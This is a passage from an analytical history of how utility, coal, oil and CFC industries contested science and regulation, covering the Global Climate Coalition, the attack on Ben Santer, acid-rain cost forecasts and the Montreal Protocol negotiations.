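On 3 February 1982 the Edison Electric Institute told readers in a *Washington Post* advertisement that the causes of acid rain were still unclear and that Congress needed more facts before it could write sensible laws. Readers could order a free booklet by Alan Katzenstein, who later wrote a similar one for the Tobacco Institute questioning the evidence that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, as bleu255 notes.

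By 1982 scientists had established that burning coal and oil was the main cause of acid rain, but they were still debating why it had spread. Companies had built taller smokestacks, which sent sulphur further from the plant, and were also burning more fuel overall. The answer affected who was to blame, but cutting sulphur emissions would reduce acid rain under either explanation.

Other open questions had more bearing on the law. Nobody knew how many lakes the acid had damaged, how quickly they would recover, or how much cutting emissions in Ohio would help a lake in New York. The government's ten-year research programme had only just begun to study these questions. A utility could have cited these gaps to argue that the benefits were too uncertain to justify the cost. The institute instead questioned the cause, where its case was much weaker.

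### Finding sympathetic scientists on climate

In 1991 coal and electricity interests tried the same approach to climate change through the Information Council on the Environment. It tested advertisements in a few small American cities, and its planners wrote that they wanted to reposition global warming as theory rather than fact. The aerosol industry had drawn the same contrast in 1975. The Edison Electric Institute carried out the campaign, according to the Climate Investigations Center. John Shlaes, then at the institute, became the GCC's executive director the following year. *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015), a collection of industry papers from another campaign group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the council a "sham".

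At first the GCC relied more on the press than on advertisements. In 1992, the day before the IPCC presented an update of its science, the coalition held a press conference with Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia and Fred Singer, a physicist who had also attacked the case against CFCs. They argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". Brulle takes this from a book by Jeremy Leggett, who was working for Greenpeace at the time. At the Rio conference that year the GCC distributed a video, *The Greening of Planet Earth*, which promoted carbon dioxide as a benefit to crops.

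From 1993 the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison planned the GCC's publicity. One aim was to find third-party experts who would support the coalition's existing claims. Before the first conference of the climate convention's member states, in 1995, the GCC sponsored a report by the forecasting company AccuWeather that found no increase in severe weather. According to the report, storms seemed more common because more people lived in once-empty areas and local media could report distant disasters quickly. Both effects are real, and careful researchers correct for them. Climate scientists nonetheless rejected the report, pointing out that the government's National Climatic Data Center had reached a different conclusion.

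It is unclear how much of this expertise the GCC paid for. Brulle found that the coalition paid spokesmen to put its case in editorials, but he could not establish whether it also paid the scientists who disputed climate change. He mentions that Singer applied for funding, which does not show that Singer received it. According to the Climate Investigations Center, the GCC funded a report on climate and health by the American Council on Science and Health in 1997. That year the council published a report on the subject that argued against cutting fossil fuel use and disclosed no corporate support. The center infers from the subject and date that this was the report the GCC funded, because it did not find the final version of the commissioned report in the GCC's files.

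### The GCC science committee's 1995 paper

In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who chaired the science committee with Womeldorff, drafted *Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer* for the coalition with John Kinsman of the Edison Electric Institute. Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, "is well established and cannot be denied" (Climate Files, *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, Climate Investigations Center online archive). He also described the remaining uncertainties, which gave the members points to emphasise.

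The last five pages of the draft covered "contrarian theories", the alternative explanations from scientists who doubted that emissions would warm the climate. Bernstein judged that these theories raised interesting questions but "do not offer convincing arguments" against the conventional explanation. He called the work of Michaels and of Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "not convincing". The GCC regularly cited both men.

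The committee removed the five pages before it approved the paper. In the approved version it wrote that claims of a significant human impact on climate so far "seem unsubstantiated".

The GCC published its year-end bulletin for the public in the same month. Climate Files' *1995 GCC Year-End Climate Watch Bulletin Vol. 3 Issue 5* quotes the coalition as saying that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that people had caused the changes in climate. The GCC cited Michaels in an article about icebergs and Lindzen in one that questioned whether scientists had reached a consensus.

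The private and public statements conflict only in part. Bernstein's sentence was about how emissions warm the climate and what effects they could have, while the bulletin was about whether they had already caused the warming so far, which scientists were still debating in 1995. Bernstein's sentence does not support Brulle's claim that the paper treated human-driven climate change as an established fact. The conflict is clearest over the experts. Bernstein had examined Michaels's and Lindzen's theories for the GCC and rejected them, but the GCC kept presenting the two men as authorities without telling the public about his assessment.

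The drafts became public through car dealers' lawsuits against vehicle emissions limits in Vermont and California, and the *New York Times* reported on them in 2009. William O'Keefe, who had chaired the coalition, told the newspaper that the group's leaders had not known of any gap between the campaign and their advisers' views. That is possible, since the science committee made the cut itself. But some of the leaders' own staff knew, because the committee included four people from the American Petroleum Institute, where O'Keefe worked, and others from Exxon, Southern Company and American Electric Power.

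The coalition did not change its public position. In a 1996 overview of its work, it called the warming part of a natural trend, and it kept stressing natural causes until at least 1999. Bernstein kept writing about uncertainty for the industry. In *Critical Issues in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Third Assessment Report*, a 2001 paper for the American Petroleum Institute, he asked whether the IPCC knew enough to assess climate change and whether people had caused some or all of the past century's warming. A scientist could accept the greenhouse effect and still consider those questions open. But the public did not see the part of his work that went against the GCC's case.

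### The attack on Ben Santer

The IPCC's second assessment made the GCC's position harder to defend. Chapter 8 dealt with whether scientists could detect a human influence on climate, and its lead author was Ben Santer, an American specialist in the statistics of climate data.

The chapter addressed a reasonable objection from critics. Models that included only carbon dioxide predicted about 1°C of warming over the past century, twice what thermometers had recorded. They also predicted more warming in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, which the observations did not show. Santer and other modellers added sulphate particles, which form from the same pollution that causes acid rain and cool the air by reflecting sunlight, mostly in the north. The pattern in the models then resembled the observations much more closely, and the match improved over time. A brighter sun would have warmed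 the stratosphere, which had cooled. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, put the chance that the match was a coincidence at about 10%. They noted that physical theory and the climate's longer history made a human influence more likely still.

Government delegates accepted the chapter in Madrid in November 1995. Santer revised it in early December in response to comments from reviewers and delegates. He clarified some passages and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. Critics noticed that some of the deleted sentences had stressed uncertainty.

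In the spring of 1996 the GCC sent journalists a memo entitled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", which echoed the term "ethnic cleansing" from the recent war in Bosnia. The trade newspaper *Energy Daily* reported the memo's charges on 22 May. On 12 June the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who wrote that he had never seen a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". His main charges were that Santer had broken the IPCC's rules by changing the text after governments had accepted it, and that the changes hid the doubts of many scientists. Seitz had not attended the meetings, and he did not contact Santer or the IPCC before publishing. Singer then accused the IPCC of tampering with the chapter for political purposes.

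Santer and about 40 other scientists and officials replied in a letter in the *Wall Street Journal* on 25 June. They argued that the rules required authors to respond to comments and that the working group's co-chairman, John Houghton, had authorised the changes. Bert Bolin, the chairman of the IPCC, wrote a separate letter with Houghton and the other co-chairman. They quoted the US government's review of the chapter, which had called it essential that the authors modify the text after the Madrid discussion. The newspaper printed only a short excerpt of this letter. In July Bolin wrote to Santer that the allegations were "completely unjustified" and that no member government had supported them. The American Meteorological Society also defended Santer.

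Edwards and Schneider concluded that Santer had acted as the IPCC expected, but they found a weakness in its rules. Governments approved the short summary for policymakers word by word, and nobody could alter it afterwards. They only "accepted" the full chapters, and the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Edwards and Schneider therefore found the GCC's reading "not … completely implausible", though they considered it a smokescreen. Schneider was hardly neutral, since he had helped to revise the text in Madrid and signed Santer's letter. An editorial in *Nature* was more critical of the revisions, saying that they may have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's conclusions, though it also called the GCC's analysis politically motivated and generally false.

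This evidence does not support the charge of fraud. The complaint that governments should have seen the final text before they accepted it had some merit, and the GCC could have made it without accusing Santer of dishonesty.

The attack did not achieve its immediate purpose. According to Brulle, governments endorsed the assessment at the climate convention's conference in Geneva that July. The American delegation quoted it at length when it announced that the United States would now support binding targets. An IPCC official called the GCC's effort "totally ineffective". But Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges, and he told Edwards and Schneider that they had kept him from his research. Other scientists could see this when they were deciding whether to lead a similar chapter.

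The GCC made the same case to officials. The State Department asked for its views before the Geneva conference, and the GCC's science committee supplied a paper that questioned Santer's integrity and objected to the phrase "discernible human influence". A few months earlier, the same committee had cut Bernstein's criticism of the contrarian theories.

### A study of 188 utility documents

Williams and colleagues (2022), in *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial*, coded 188 documents on climate change that utilities, their trade associations, research bodies and affiliated groups produced between 1968 and 2019. The study followed the design of a 2017 paper by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, which compared ExxonMobil's public statements with the findings of its own scientists.

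Before 1980 the utilities' messages were generally in line with the science. In 1977, for example, the Electric Power Research Institute wrote that fossil fuel combustion would be "essentially unacceptable" if climate change turned out to be a major concern. Between 1990 and 2000 utility organisations founded and funded front groups that promoted doubt and denial. After 2000 the industry largely accepted that people were warming the climate but gave reasons for delay, such as the responsibility of other countries or the promise of "clean coal".

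The study's researchers drew a representative subset from the journals of the Edison Electric Institute and the Electric Power Research Institute, but they also collected documents from watchdog groups, according to Grist's *America's electric utilities spent decades spreading climate misinformation*. Watchdog groups look for incriminating material, so denial probably makes up a larger share of the sample than of everything the industry published. The sample also reveals less about individual utilities, because the two institutes wrote or distributed most of the documents.

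In 1989 the Edison Electric Institute called any plan for "urgent and extreme action" on utilities' carbon dioxide "premature at best". This is an opinion about policy, and a utility executive could have held it while accepting all the science. It is evidence of delay, but much weaker evidence of deception than the GCC's treatment of Bernstein's paper.

The researchers were open about their purpose. Leah Stokes, one of them, writes in UC Santa Barbara's *Defiant Energy* that she set out to examine the utilities' role in promoting denial, and that Emily Williams, the lead author, had campaigned for fossil fuel divestment. This does not invalidate the coding, which other researchers can repeat, but it is a reason to treat the university's press release, *Denial, Doubt and Delay*, with more caution than the study. The release blames the worst utilities for slowing the country's move away from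 fossil fuels, which a study of industry publications cannot measure. Williams told Grist that the team had "just scratched the surface" and that more documents might emerge.

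## Forecasting high costs

Governments have to weigh what a limit would cost, so a cost forecast is a legitimate argument against one. Such a forecast is hard to check, because the actual cost is unknown until the limit takes effect and stays unknown if the forecast helps to defeat the limit. CFC producers, electric utilities and the GCC all warned of high costs. Some of their figures were misleading or far too high, though government officials and independent economists also overestimated some of the same costs.

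### How economists build a cost forecast

Economists start with a baseline, an estimate of what companies would emit without a limit. They subtract the limit to find the required cut, then multiply it by the cost of removing each ton. If utilities would otherwise emit 18 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year and the law allows 9 million, they must cut 9 million tons, which at $300 a ton costs $2.7 billion a year. With a baseline of 20 million tons and a cost of $400 a ton, the same law would cost $4.4 billion a year. A legislator might find either set of assumptions reasonable, but the second raises the estimated cost by 63%.

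Forecasters can easily set the baseline too high by extending a past trend. ICF Resources, a consultancy that costed two proposed acid rain laws in the 1980s, forecast that utilities' sulphur dioxide emissions would rise steadily from 16.3 million tons a year without new controls. But emissions from the plants that the 1990 law later covered fell between 1985 and 1993, before the law took effect (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

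The forecast cost per ton depends on how the economist assumes utilities will cut emissions. A utility can install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, or burn lower-sulphur coal. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Curbing Acid Rain* (1986), one option for cutting 10 million tons required the 50 highest-emitting plants to install scrubbers. Another taxed emissions at $600 a ton and let utilities choose the method. A forecast that assumes compulsory scrubbers will usually be higher because it rules out cheaper methods.

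A forecast of costs alone also can't show whether a limit is worth having. Schmalensee and Stavins put the benefits of the US sulphur programme at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Over 95% of the benefits came from better health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. When Congress passed the law, some economists expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs, and much of the evidence on fine particles came later. The utilities' forecasts left out the health benefits, which the law's supporters had largely missed too.

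### DuPont's figures for the CFC industry

In 1975, when DuPont was warning about the cost of hasty regulation, a company spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 Americans, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. But a ban would have cost the economy the whole $8 billion only if people had stopped buying refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, rather than buying versions made without CFCs.

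The cost of conversion included the higher price of substitutes, investment in new factories and equipment that owners had to scrap early. Maxwell and Briscoe report that each substitute required hundreds of millions of dollars in capital investment, and that companies expected to charge five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. If customers had replaced the entire billion-dollar-a-year CFC market at those prices, they would have paid an extra $4 billion to $9 billion a year for chemicals. The real figure was probably well below this, because buyers use less of a chemical when its price rises and aerosol makers had already switched to other propellants.

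The cost to each customer was small, because CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. Industrial users worried more about having to replace equipment they already owned. American CFC producers lost money when the government banned aerosol uses in 1978. Maxwell and Briscoe put the loss at about 20% of the global market, but part of it was a gain for companies that sold other propellants.

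### The acid rain mailing and the industry's forecasts

In 1986, Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain sent a letter to more than 600,000 people claiming that the acid rain bill would cost industry and utilities some $110 billion and raise electricity rates by 30%, according to Global Energy Monitor. Despite its name, the group was funded by companies including Peabody, Southern Company, Consolidation Coal, Ohio Edison and Indianapolis Power and Light. That September the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Industry's Covert War On an Acid Rain Bill".

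The $110 billion figure is hard to judge without knowing the period it covered. Economists estimated that the early acid rain proposals, which generally required many plants to install scrubbers, would cost $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year, according to *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (Ellerman, 2003). At that annual cost, the total would reach $110 billion after 15 to 31 years. The group may have added up decades of annual costs, which a reader could mistake for an immediate bill. The 30% rise in electricity rates is harder to explain, because three years later a study for the GCC forecast that cutting carbon emissions by a fifth, a much harder task for coal plants, would raise households' power costs by 15%.

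Industry groups also forecast high costs during the debate over the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. *Debunking Clean Air Scare Tactics*, a 2010 blog post by Cochran for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had supported the law, lists several of these forecasts. The Edison Electric Institute predicted that the amendments would cost utilities up to $4.5 billion a year. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of large companies, put the total economic cost at $104 billion a year, and the utility American Electric Power warned of "the potential destruction of the Midwest economy".

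The Edison Electric Institute's figure was in line with other estimates. Ellerman found that estimates for the sulphur programme, made around the time Congress passed it, ranged from $2.3 billion to $6 billion a year. The Business Roundtable's figure was 23 times the institute's, but the two probably don't measure the same thing, because the amendments also dealt with smog and toxic pollutants. J. Laurence Kulp, the former director of the government's acid rain research, wrote for the Cato Institute in 1990 that cutting about 10 million tons a year would cost "tens of billions of dollars" over roughly a decade. Annual costs of $2.3 billion to $6 billion would add up to a similar total.

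### Working out the cost of the sulphur programme

The 1990 law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Starting in 1995, the government gave power plants tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A utility that cut more than it had to could sell its spare allowances or save them for later. The limits applied first to the 263 most polluting generating units, and from 2000 to almost every fossil-fuelled plant in the country.

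The annual cost of the full cut is 10 million tons multiplied by the cost per ton, but accounts of the programme use very different costs per ton. In *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998), Smith, Platt and Ellerman found that the original forecasts for the full programme ranged from $225 to $500 a ton, and that utilities paid about $200 a ton on average in the first years. Ellerman reports that allowances sold for about $100, and sometimes less, in late 1995 and most of 1996. Cochran reports an industry forecast of $1,000 to $1,500 a ton, citing a congressional committee's 2009 factsheet.

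| Cost per ton | What the figure is | Annual cost of cutting 10 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000–1,500 | Industry forecast, according to Cochran | $10–15 billion |
| $225–500 | Original forecasts, according to Smith and colleagues | $2.25–5 billion |
| About $200 | Average cost utilities paid in the first years | $2 billion |
| About $100 | Price of an allowance in 1996 | $1 billion |

Comparing the first and last rows suggests that industry overestimated the cost by a factor of 10 to 15. Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, made this comparison in 1997 when defending new air quality standards. Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998), a trade magazine, quotes her testimony that industry had projected about $1,500 an allowance and that allowances were then selling for less than $100. Smith and colleagues answered that the initial estimates had never exceeded $1,000 a ton and that Browner had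 compared two different measures.

An allowance price reflects the cost of cutting one more ton, not the average cost per ton. A scrubber costs little to run once it is built, so a utility can profit by selling spare allowances for much less than its full cost per ton. Ellerman reports an estimate that utilities spent $726 million on compliance in 1995, including about $375 million in fixed costs for scrubbers and $89 million to run them. *SO2 Allowance Trading*, an economic study of the programme, also attributes the low price to utilities having postponed the most expensive investments.

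Smith and colleagues' average of $200 is a better measure, and the first year's results support it. Utilities cut 3.9 million tons in 1995 at a cost of $726 million, or about $186 a ton. By this measure, the original forecasts for the full programme were too high by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5. Ellerman also compared the 1995 cost with forecasts made a few years earlier for the same phase. The actual cost was 3–15% above forecasts that assumed utilities would trade allowances freely, and 20–35% below those that assumed they would trade little.

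Forecasts of the total cost were further off than forecasts of the cost per ton, because the programme had to cut emissions by less than expected. Later estimates for 2010 put the annual cost at $1 billion to $1.4 billion, compared with the original range of $2.3 billion to $6 billion. The programme still met its goals. All 435 participating units complied in 1995, according to the Energy Information Administration, and by 2007 annual emissions from power plants had fallen to the long-term target of 8.95 million tons.

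### What forecasters could reasonably have missed

Much of the saving came from railway deregulation, which had nothing to do with acid rain. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1980 that let railways set their own rates. The cost of shipping coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to power stations in the Midwest then fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. This coal was cheap to mine and low in sulphur, and utilities found inexpensive ways to adapt Midwestern boilers, which were designed for a different kind of coal.

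Some plants switched to western coal simply because it had become cheaper. Ellerman and a colleague estimated that this reduced the cut the law had to achieve in its first phase by about 1.7 million tons, around half of what early forecasters had expected. Ellerman also summarises the work of another team of economists, who found that the cost of cutting an extra ton roughly halved between 1985 and 1994. They attributed 80% of the fall to cheaper low-sulphur coal and the rest to better technology.

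The same team estimated that the full programme would cost $2.67 billion a year in 2010 with 1989 prices and technology and a fixed limit for every plant. With 1995 prices, continued technical progress and efficient trading, it would cost $1.04 billion. An honest economist in 1989 could therefore have forecast a cost more than twice as high as one forecast ten years later.

Forecasters in the mid-1980s were also estimating the costs of different bills from the one that became law in 1990, and most of those bills relied on compulsory scrubbers. The 1990 law let utilities choose the cheapest method. Of the units in the first phase, 52% mainly switched or blended coal, while about 10% installed scrubbers. A utility that forecast high costs for compulsory scrubbers may therefore have been right about the bill it opposed.

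Government forecasters also overestimated costs. Cochran, who argues that industry exaggerated, writes that the programme cost much less than the EPA had projected. The EPA had no obvious reason to inflate the cost of a programme it would run.

Some of the saving was foreseeable. By 1990, rail rates had been falling for about a decade and emissions from the affected plants for five years. Swift, a lawyer at the Environmental Law Institute, argued in 1996 that the law encouraged railways to invest, which lowered the price of low-sulphur coal further. Forecasters who assumed constant coal prices missed this effect, and most would have found it hard to estimate.

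### The studies of climate policy

The GCC commissioned its first economic study within weeks of its founding. According to Brulle, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, forecast in July 1989 that cutting carbon emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. He also lists later studies by six consulting firms.

One of these firms, Charles River Associates, is the subject of *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021), a history of economists whom the oil industry hired to estimate the costs of climate policies. Franta found that the American Petroleum Institute paid for most of the firm's early climate studies. Brulle counts the firm's work among the GCC's, and William O'Keefe was a leader of both the Institute and the GCC.

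In 1991 David Montgomery, an economist at the firm, forecast that cutting US carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national income by 1.7% by 2020. The same year, the Department of Energy forecast that the same cut would need a tax of $500 a ton. The oil industry's estimate was lower than the government's, but the Bush administration also opposed binding limits, so it had its own reasons to favour a high figure.

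Franta describes how Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford estimated the cost of the proposed Kyoto limits in 1997. They assumed that without a treaty, emissions in developed countries would grow by about 60% by 2030, which made the required cut very large. They also assumed that people would reduce emissions mainly by using less energy, and calculated that this would require a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030. In their model, clean energy could replace fossil fuels only at six times the price, or four times if it turned out cheaper than expected, and these ratios never fell. They did not count the benefits of slowing climate change.

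Some of these choices are defensible, since economists can only use past behaviour to estimate how people respond to prices, and nobody in 1997 knew how much clean energy would cost in 2030. But by fixing the price of clean energy for decades, the three economists ruled out the kind of improvement that had already reduced the cost of cutting sulphur. Montgomery told Congress that the uncertainties were "all on the upside", although his own team had included a case in which clean energy was cheaper than expected.

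Bernstein, who is not the Lenny Bernstein who drafted the GCC's science paper, later told Franta that the models "did not look at the benefit side". He thought they were suitable for comparing ways of reaching the same climate goal, but not for arguing against taking any action. He believed that the petroleum institute knew in advance that the models would show a cost. He still considers the analyses sound, but regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". Brulle writes that Bernstein said the economists had intentionally neglected the costs of inaction, but the remarks Franta quotes describe only a known limitation of the models that benefited the client.

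The industry and its allies often overstated what the studies had found. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, O'Keefe cited the firm's work to warn of a 2% fall in national income in the late 1990s, although Montgomery had forecast a 1.7% fall by 2020. In 1997 Senator Chuck Hagel told the Senate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1% a year, rising to 3%. The firm had forecast losses of $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030, according to a Mobil advertisement. The 2010 loss was roughly 1% of the economy's expected size, so Hagel seems to have confused a smaller economy with slower growth. If growth were one percentage point lower every year from 1997, the economy would be about 12% smaller by 2010.

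In June 1998 the GCC circulated a study it had commissioned from the forecasting company WEFA, which estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would directly cost a family of four $2,700. The White House estimated that the treaty would cost $7 billion to $12 billion a year, or about $100 to $180 for every four people in a population of 270 million. If WEFA meant an annual cost, its figure was at least 15 times as high. The protocol also allowed countries to trade emissions, so different assumptions about trading probably explain part of the gap, as they had with sulphur.

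Nobody can say which estimate was closer, because the United States never adopted the limits. The sulphur programme is only a partial guide to the cost of cutting carbon. The Cato Institute later conceded that some sulphur forecasts had been too high, but argued that the reasons did not apply to carbon dioxide. This is partly right, since a power station can buy coal with less sulphur but all coal contains carbon. That difference doesn't show that cutting carbon would stay as expensive as the consultants assumed.

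Readers could have judged the forecasts better if they had known who paid for them. Charles River Associates acknowledged the petroleum institute's funding in its 1991 report, but O'Keefe's letter to the *New York Times*, Hagel's speech and Mobil's advertisements did not mention it. The industry also used the firm's results in its 1997 advertising campaign against the treaty. That year the energy researcher Florentin Krause pointed out that the studies ignored how companies and households would innovate once a treaty limited emissions. In 2013 Senator James Inhofe nevertheless called the firm credible and said that, to his knowledge, no one had challenged it.

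## Influencing governments' positions in the negotiations

Only governments vote at treaty negotiations, so a company that wants to change the text has to work through one of them. It can advise the officials who write a delegation's instructions, or place its own staff on the delegation. It can also attend as an observer and lobby delegates from many countries. If the company opposes the agreed text, it can lobby the legislature that must ratify the treaty. The CFC producers, the electricity industry and the GCC all tried these methods, and were most successful where officials already agreed with them.

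### Objecting to both national and global limits

American companies opposed national limits on CFCs and greenhouse gases, arguing that other countries would go on producing or emitting them and that foreign rivals would gain. They then opposed international limits that left some countries out.

Each part of the argument has some merit. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s, so all the American plants together had less than half of the world's capacity. Even a complete American ban would have left most of the world's production running. But a company that makes both parts is asking every country to accept limits at the same time, and governments rarely agree to that in a first treaty.

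A company's response when governments offer a global limit is one way to judge whether it means the argument. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations on the protocol opened.

The GCC never accepted a binding limit. In July 1989 it told Congress that action by the United States alone would be inappropriate and counterproductive, and in September 1990 it argued that any agreement must include developing countries. At the Rio conference in 1992 it asked developing countries to cut emissions at the same time as industrialised ones, a demand they were certain to refuse. Brulle concludes that the GCC designed it to rule out binding cuts. He infers the motive largely from the effect. Some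 members, such as steelmakers, also had reason to worry about competitors in countries without limits.

A treaty can deal with both objections. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply instead of exempting them, and its trade bans penalised countries that stayed out.

### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

In April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, according to NJIT's chronology. In October it published an advance notice of further rules, which described its plans and invited comments before it drafted a regulation. DuPont helped organise the Alliance with other large producers and users to resist the plan.

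The Alliance eventually had about 500 member companies. Only a few firms made CFCs, but businesses all over the country used them, so the Alliance could present the rules as a threat to many employers outside the chemical industry. In July 1981 officials held hearings in Washington on how to protect small businesses.

The EPA did not turn its notice into a rule, but Maxwell and Briscoe attribute little of this to the Alliance. They argue that public interest had faded after the ban on aerosol sprays, so the industry no longer needed a lobby to discourage further regulation. The National Academy of Sciences was also lowering its estimates of ozone loss, and the Reagan administration, which took office three months after the notice, had little sympathy for new environmental rules. Any of these could have been enough to stop the proposal, so the Alliance's contribution is hard to isolate.

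In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" and so endanger health or welfare, without requiring proof that the harm had occurred. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to follow up its shelved notice. The agency agreed to a timetable that required a final decision by late 1987, so the Alliance's members again faced possible national rules while governments were negotiating the protocol.

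### The European production cap

European producers supported a limit, but one that would not restrict them for years. In March 1980 the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, banned any increase in its members' capacity to produce the two main CFCs and required a 30% cut in their use in aerosols from the 1976 level. The EC defined capacity as what a plant could make if it ran 24 hours a day for as many days a year as normal maintenance allowed. By this measure the Community could make 480,000 tonnes a year, its delegate said in Geneva in October 1984, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984).

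The plants were running at only about 65% of capacity, so producers could raise their output by more than half before reaching the limit. The European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985), a paper for the negotiators, calculated that the Community might reach the limit by 2000.

The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland had proposed a different approach in 1983, a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, they pointed out that some of them had already shown the alternatives to be effective and affordable. They became known as the Toronto Group, after an informal meeting that Canada hosted.

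By January 1985 the Toronto Group was offering each country a choice of four measures. A country could cut its aerosol use to 20% of the peak level, ban all but essential aerosol uses, cut aerosol use to 30% and also cap production capacity, or cut its total CFC use by 20%. The choice let governments that had already banned sprays count those bans. It also suited the American producers, who had lost their aerosol sales in 1978 and whose European rivals would now lose theirs. The EC's cap suited the European producers because they had spare capacity and still sold CFCs for sprays.

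### Comparing the cap with the aerosol ban

The European Commission had a serious argument that a ban on sprays would only postpone the problem if other uses of CFCs kept growing. Among the companies that reported their production, CFC sales for aerosols fell from 432,000 tonnes in 1976 to 212,000 in 1983, but sales for other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000. The Commission called the Toronto Group's proposal a "multi-option to disaster".

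The table compares the two policies using the Commission's own figures. Non-aerosol use is assumed to grow by 3% a year, the rate the Commission used in its projections. The aerosol ban takes full effect in 1983. Under the cap, production is limited to 1 million tonnes, which the Commission considered a safe level for the reporting companies, and aerosol use stays at its 1983 level.

| Year | Production with a complete aerosol ban (tonnes) | Production with the cap (tonnes) |
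|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 433,000 | 645,000 |
| 1993 | 582,000 | 794,000 |
| 2003 | 782,000 | 994,000 |
| 2013 | 1,051,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2023 | 1,412,000 | 1,000,000 |

The cap has no effect on production for about 20 years. The aerosol ban immediately cuts production by a third, but production keeps rising and passes the level of the cap after about 28 years. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the total released matters more than the amount in any one year, and on these assumptions the total is lower under the ban until the late 2020s. Europe was therefore right that an aerosol ban could not be a permanent solution, but that was no reason to reject it as a first step. The Canadian delegate had presented it as a first step that governments would review as research continued.

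Both sides also cited recent models in which ozone could fall suddenly once chlorine passed a critical level. The American delegate gave this as a reason to cut emissions at once, while the EC's delegate argued that only a permanent ceiling could keep chlorine below that level.

The European chemical manufacturers' federation, which attended as an observer, supported the EC with model calculations by two researchers at a Belgian institute, Guy Brasseur and Anne de Rudder. According to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985), the federation concluded that the threat was distant even with significant growth in CFCs, and that an aerosol ban would add little to the protection a cap provided. The researchers had used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and cannot show a regional loss like the one British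 scientists reported over Antarctica four months later.

Other delegates objected that under the cap, a country without CFC plants would have to buy from existing producers, and several experts feared that this would discourage developing countries from joining. The Canadian delegate warned that a global cap could transfer large sums from developing countries to producers in rich ones. The EC's delegate conceded in October 1984 that countries without plants might need special arrangements, and the EC later added an exemption for developing countries' vital needs.

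### How European companies influenced the Community's position

Benedick told the Senate that the EC had relied largely on "self-serving data and contentions" from a few companies, including ICI, Atochem and the German firm Hoechst. He added that company executives often served on official delegations, and that during the protocol negotiations the Americans came across an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

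He was describing his opponents nearly 20 years later, but the detail about the letterhead is specific and suggests that a company wrote at least one of the Community's instructions. This doesn't show that the governments would otherwise have chosen a different policy. Atochem belonged to Elf Aquitaine, an oil company that the French state controlled, so the French government had its own financial interest in CFCs.

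The Community's procedures also helped the producers, because persuading one important government could be enough to hold back the whole Community. Haas (1992) explains in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a small committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' meetings drafted the EC's position. When Britain was not one of the three, the small committee could support stricter controls. But the full committee worked by consensus, so Britain could still block them.

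The negotiators also relied on industry for basic facts. In October 1984 several experts asked the manufacturers' observers to collect worldwide figures on CFC production and use. The working group learned that it had proved impossible to get data from countries whose producers did not report to the US industry's trade body, and UNEP had failed to get them too.

Governments sometimes resisted controls more strongly than companies did. Benedick reports that Britain stopped funding the Antarctic research team that had discovered the ozone hole, and that American chemical manufacturers paid for the work instead. He attributes the British decision to "obvious political motives", but offers no document to support this. In 1987 some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and have Benedick dismissed. Opponents of controls suggested that people could protect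 themselves with hats and sunglasses. According to Benedick, American industry stayed out of this campaign. Reagan decided in favour of strong controls.

In January 1985 the working group could not agree on either the cap or the Toronto Group's options, and sent both texts to the Vienna conference. The governments there could not agree either, so in March they adopted a convention without limits on CFCs and agreed to keep negotiating a protocol. The European producers had avoided an aerosol ban for the time being, but the EC had not won international support for its cap.

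### Britain and the Helsinki Protocol

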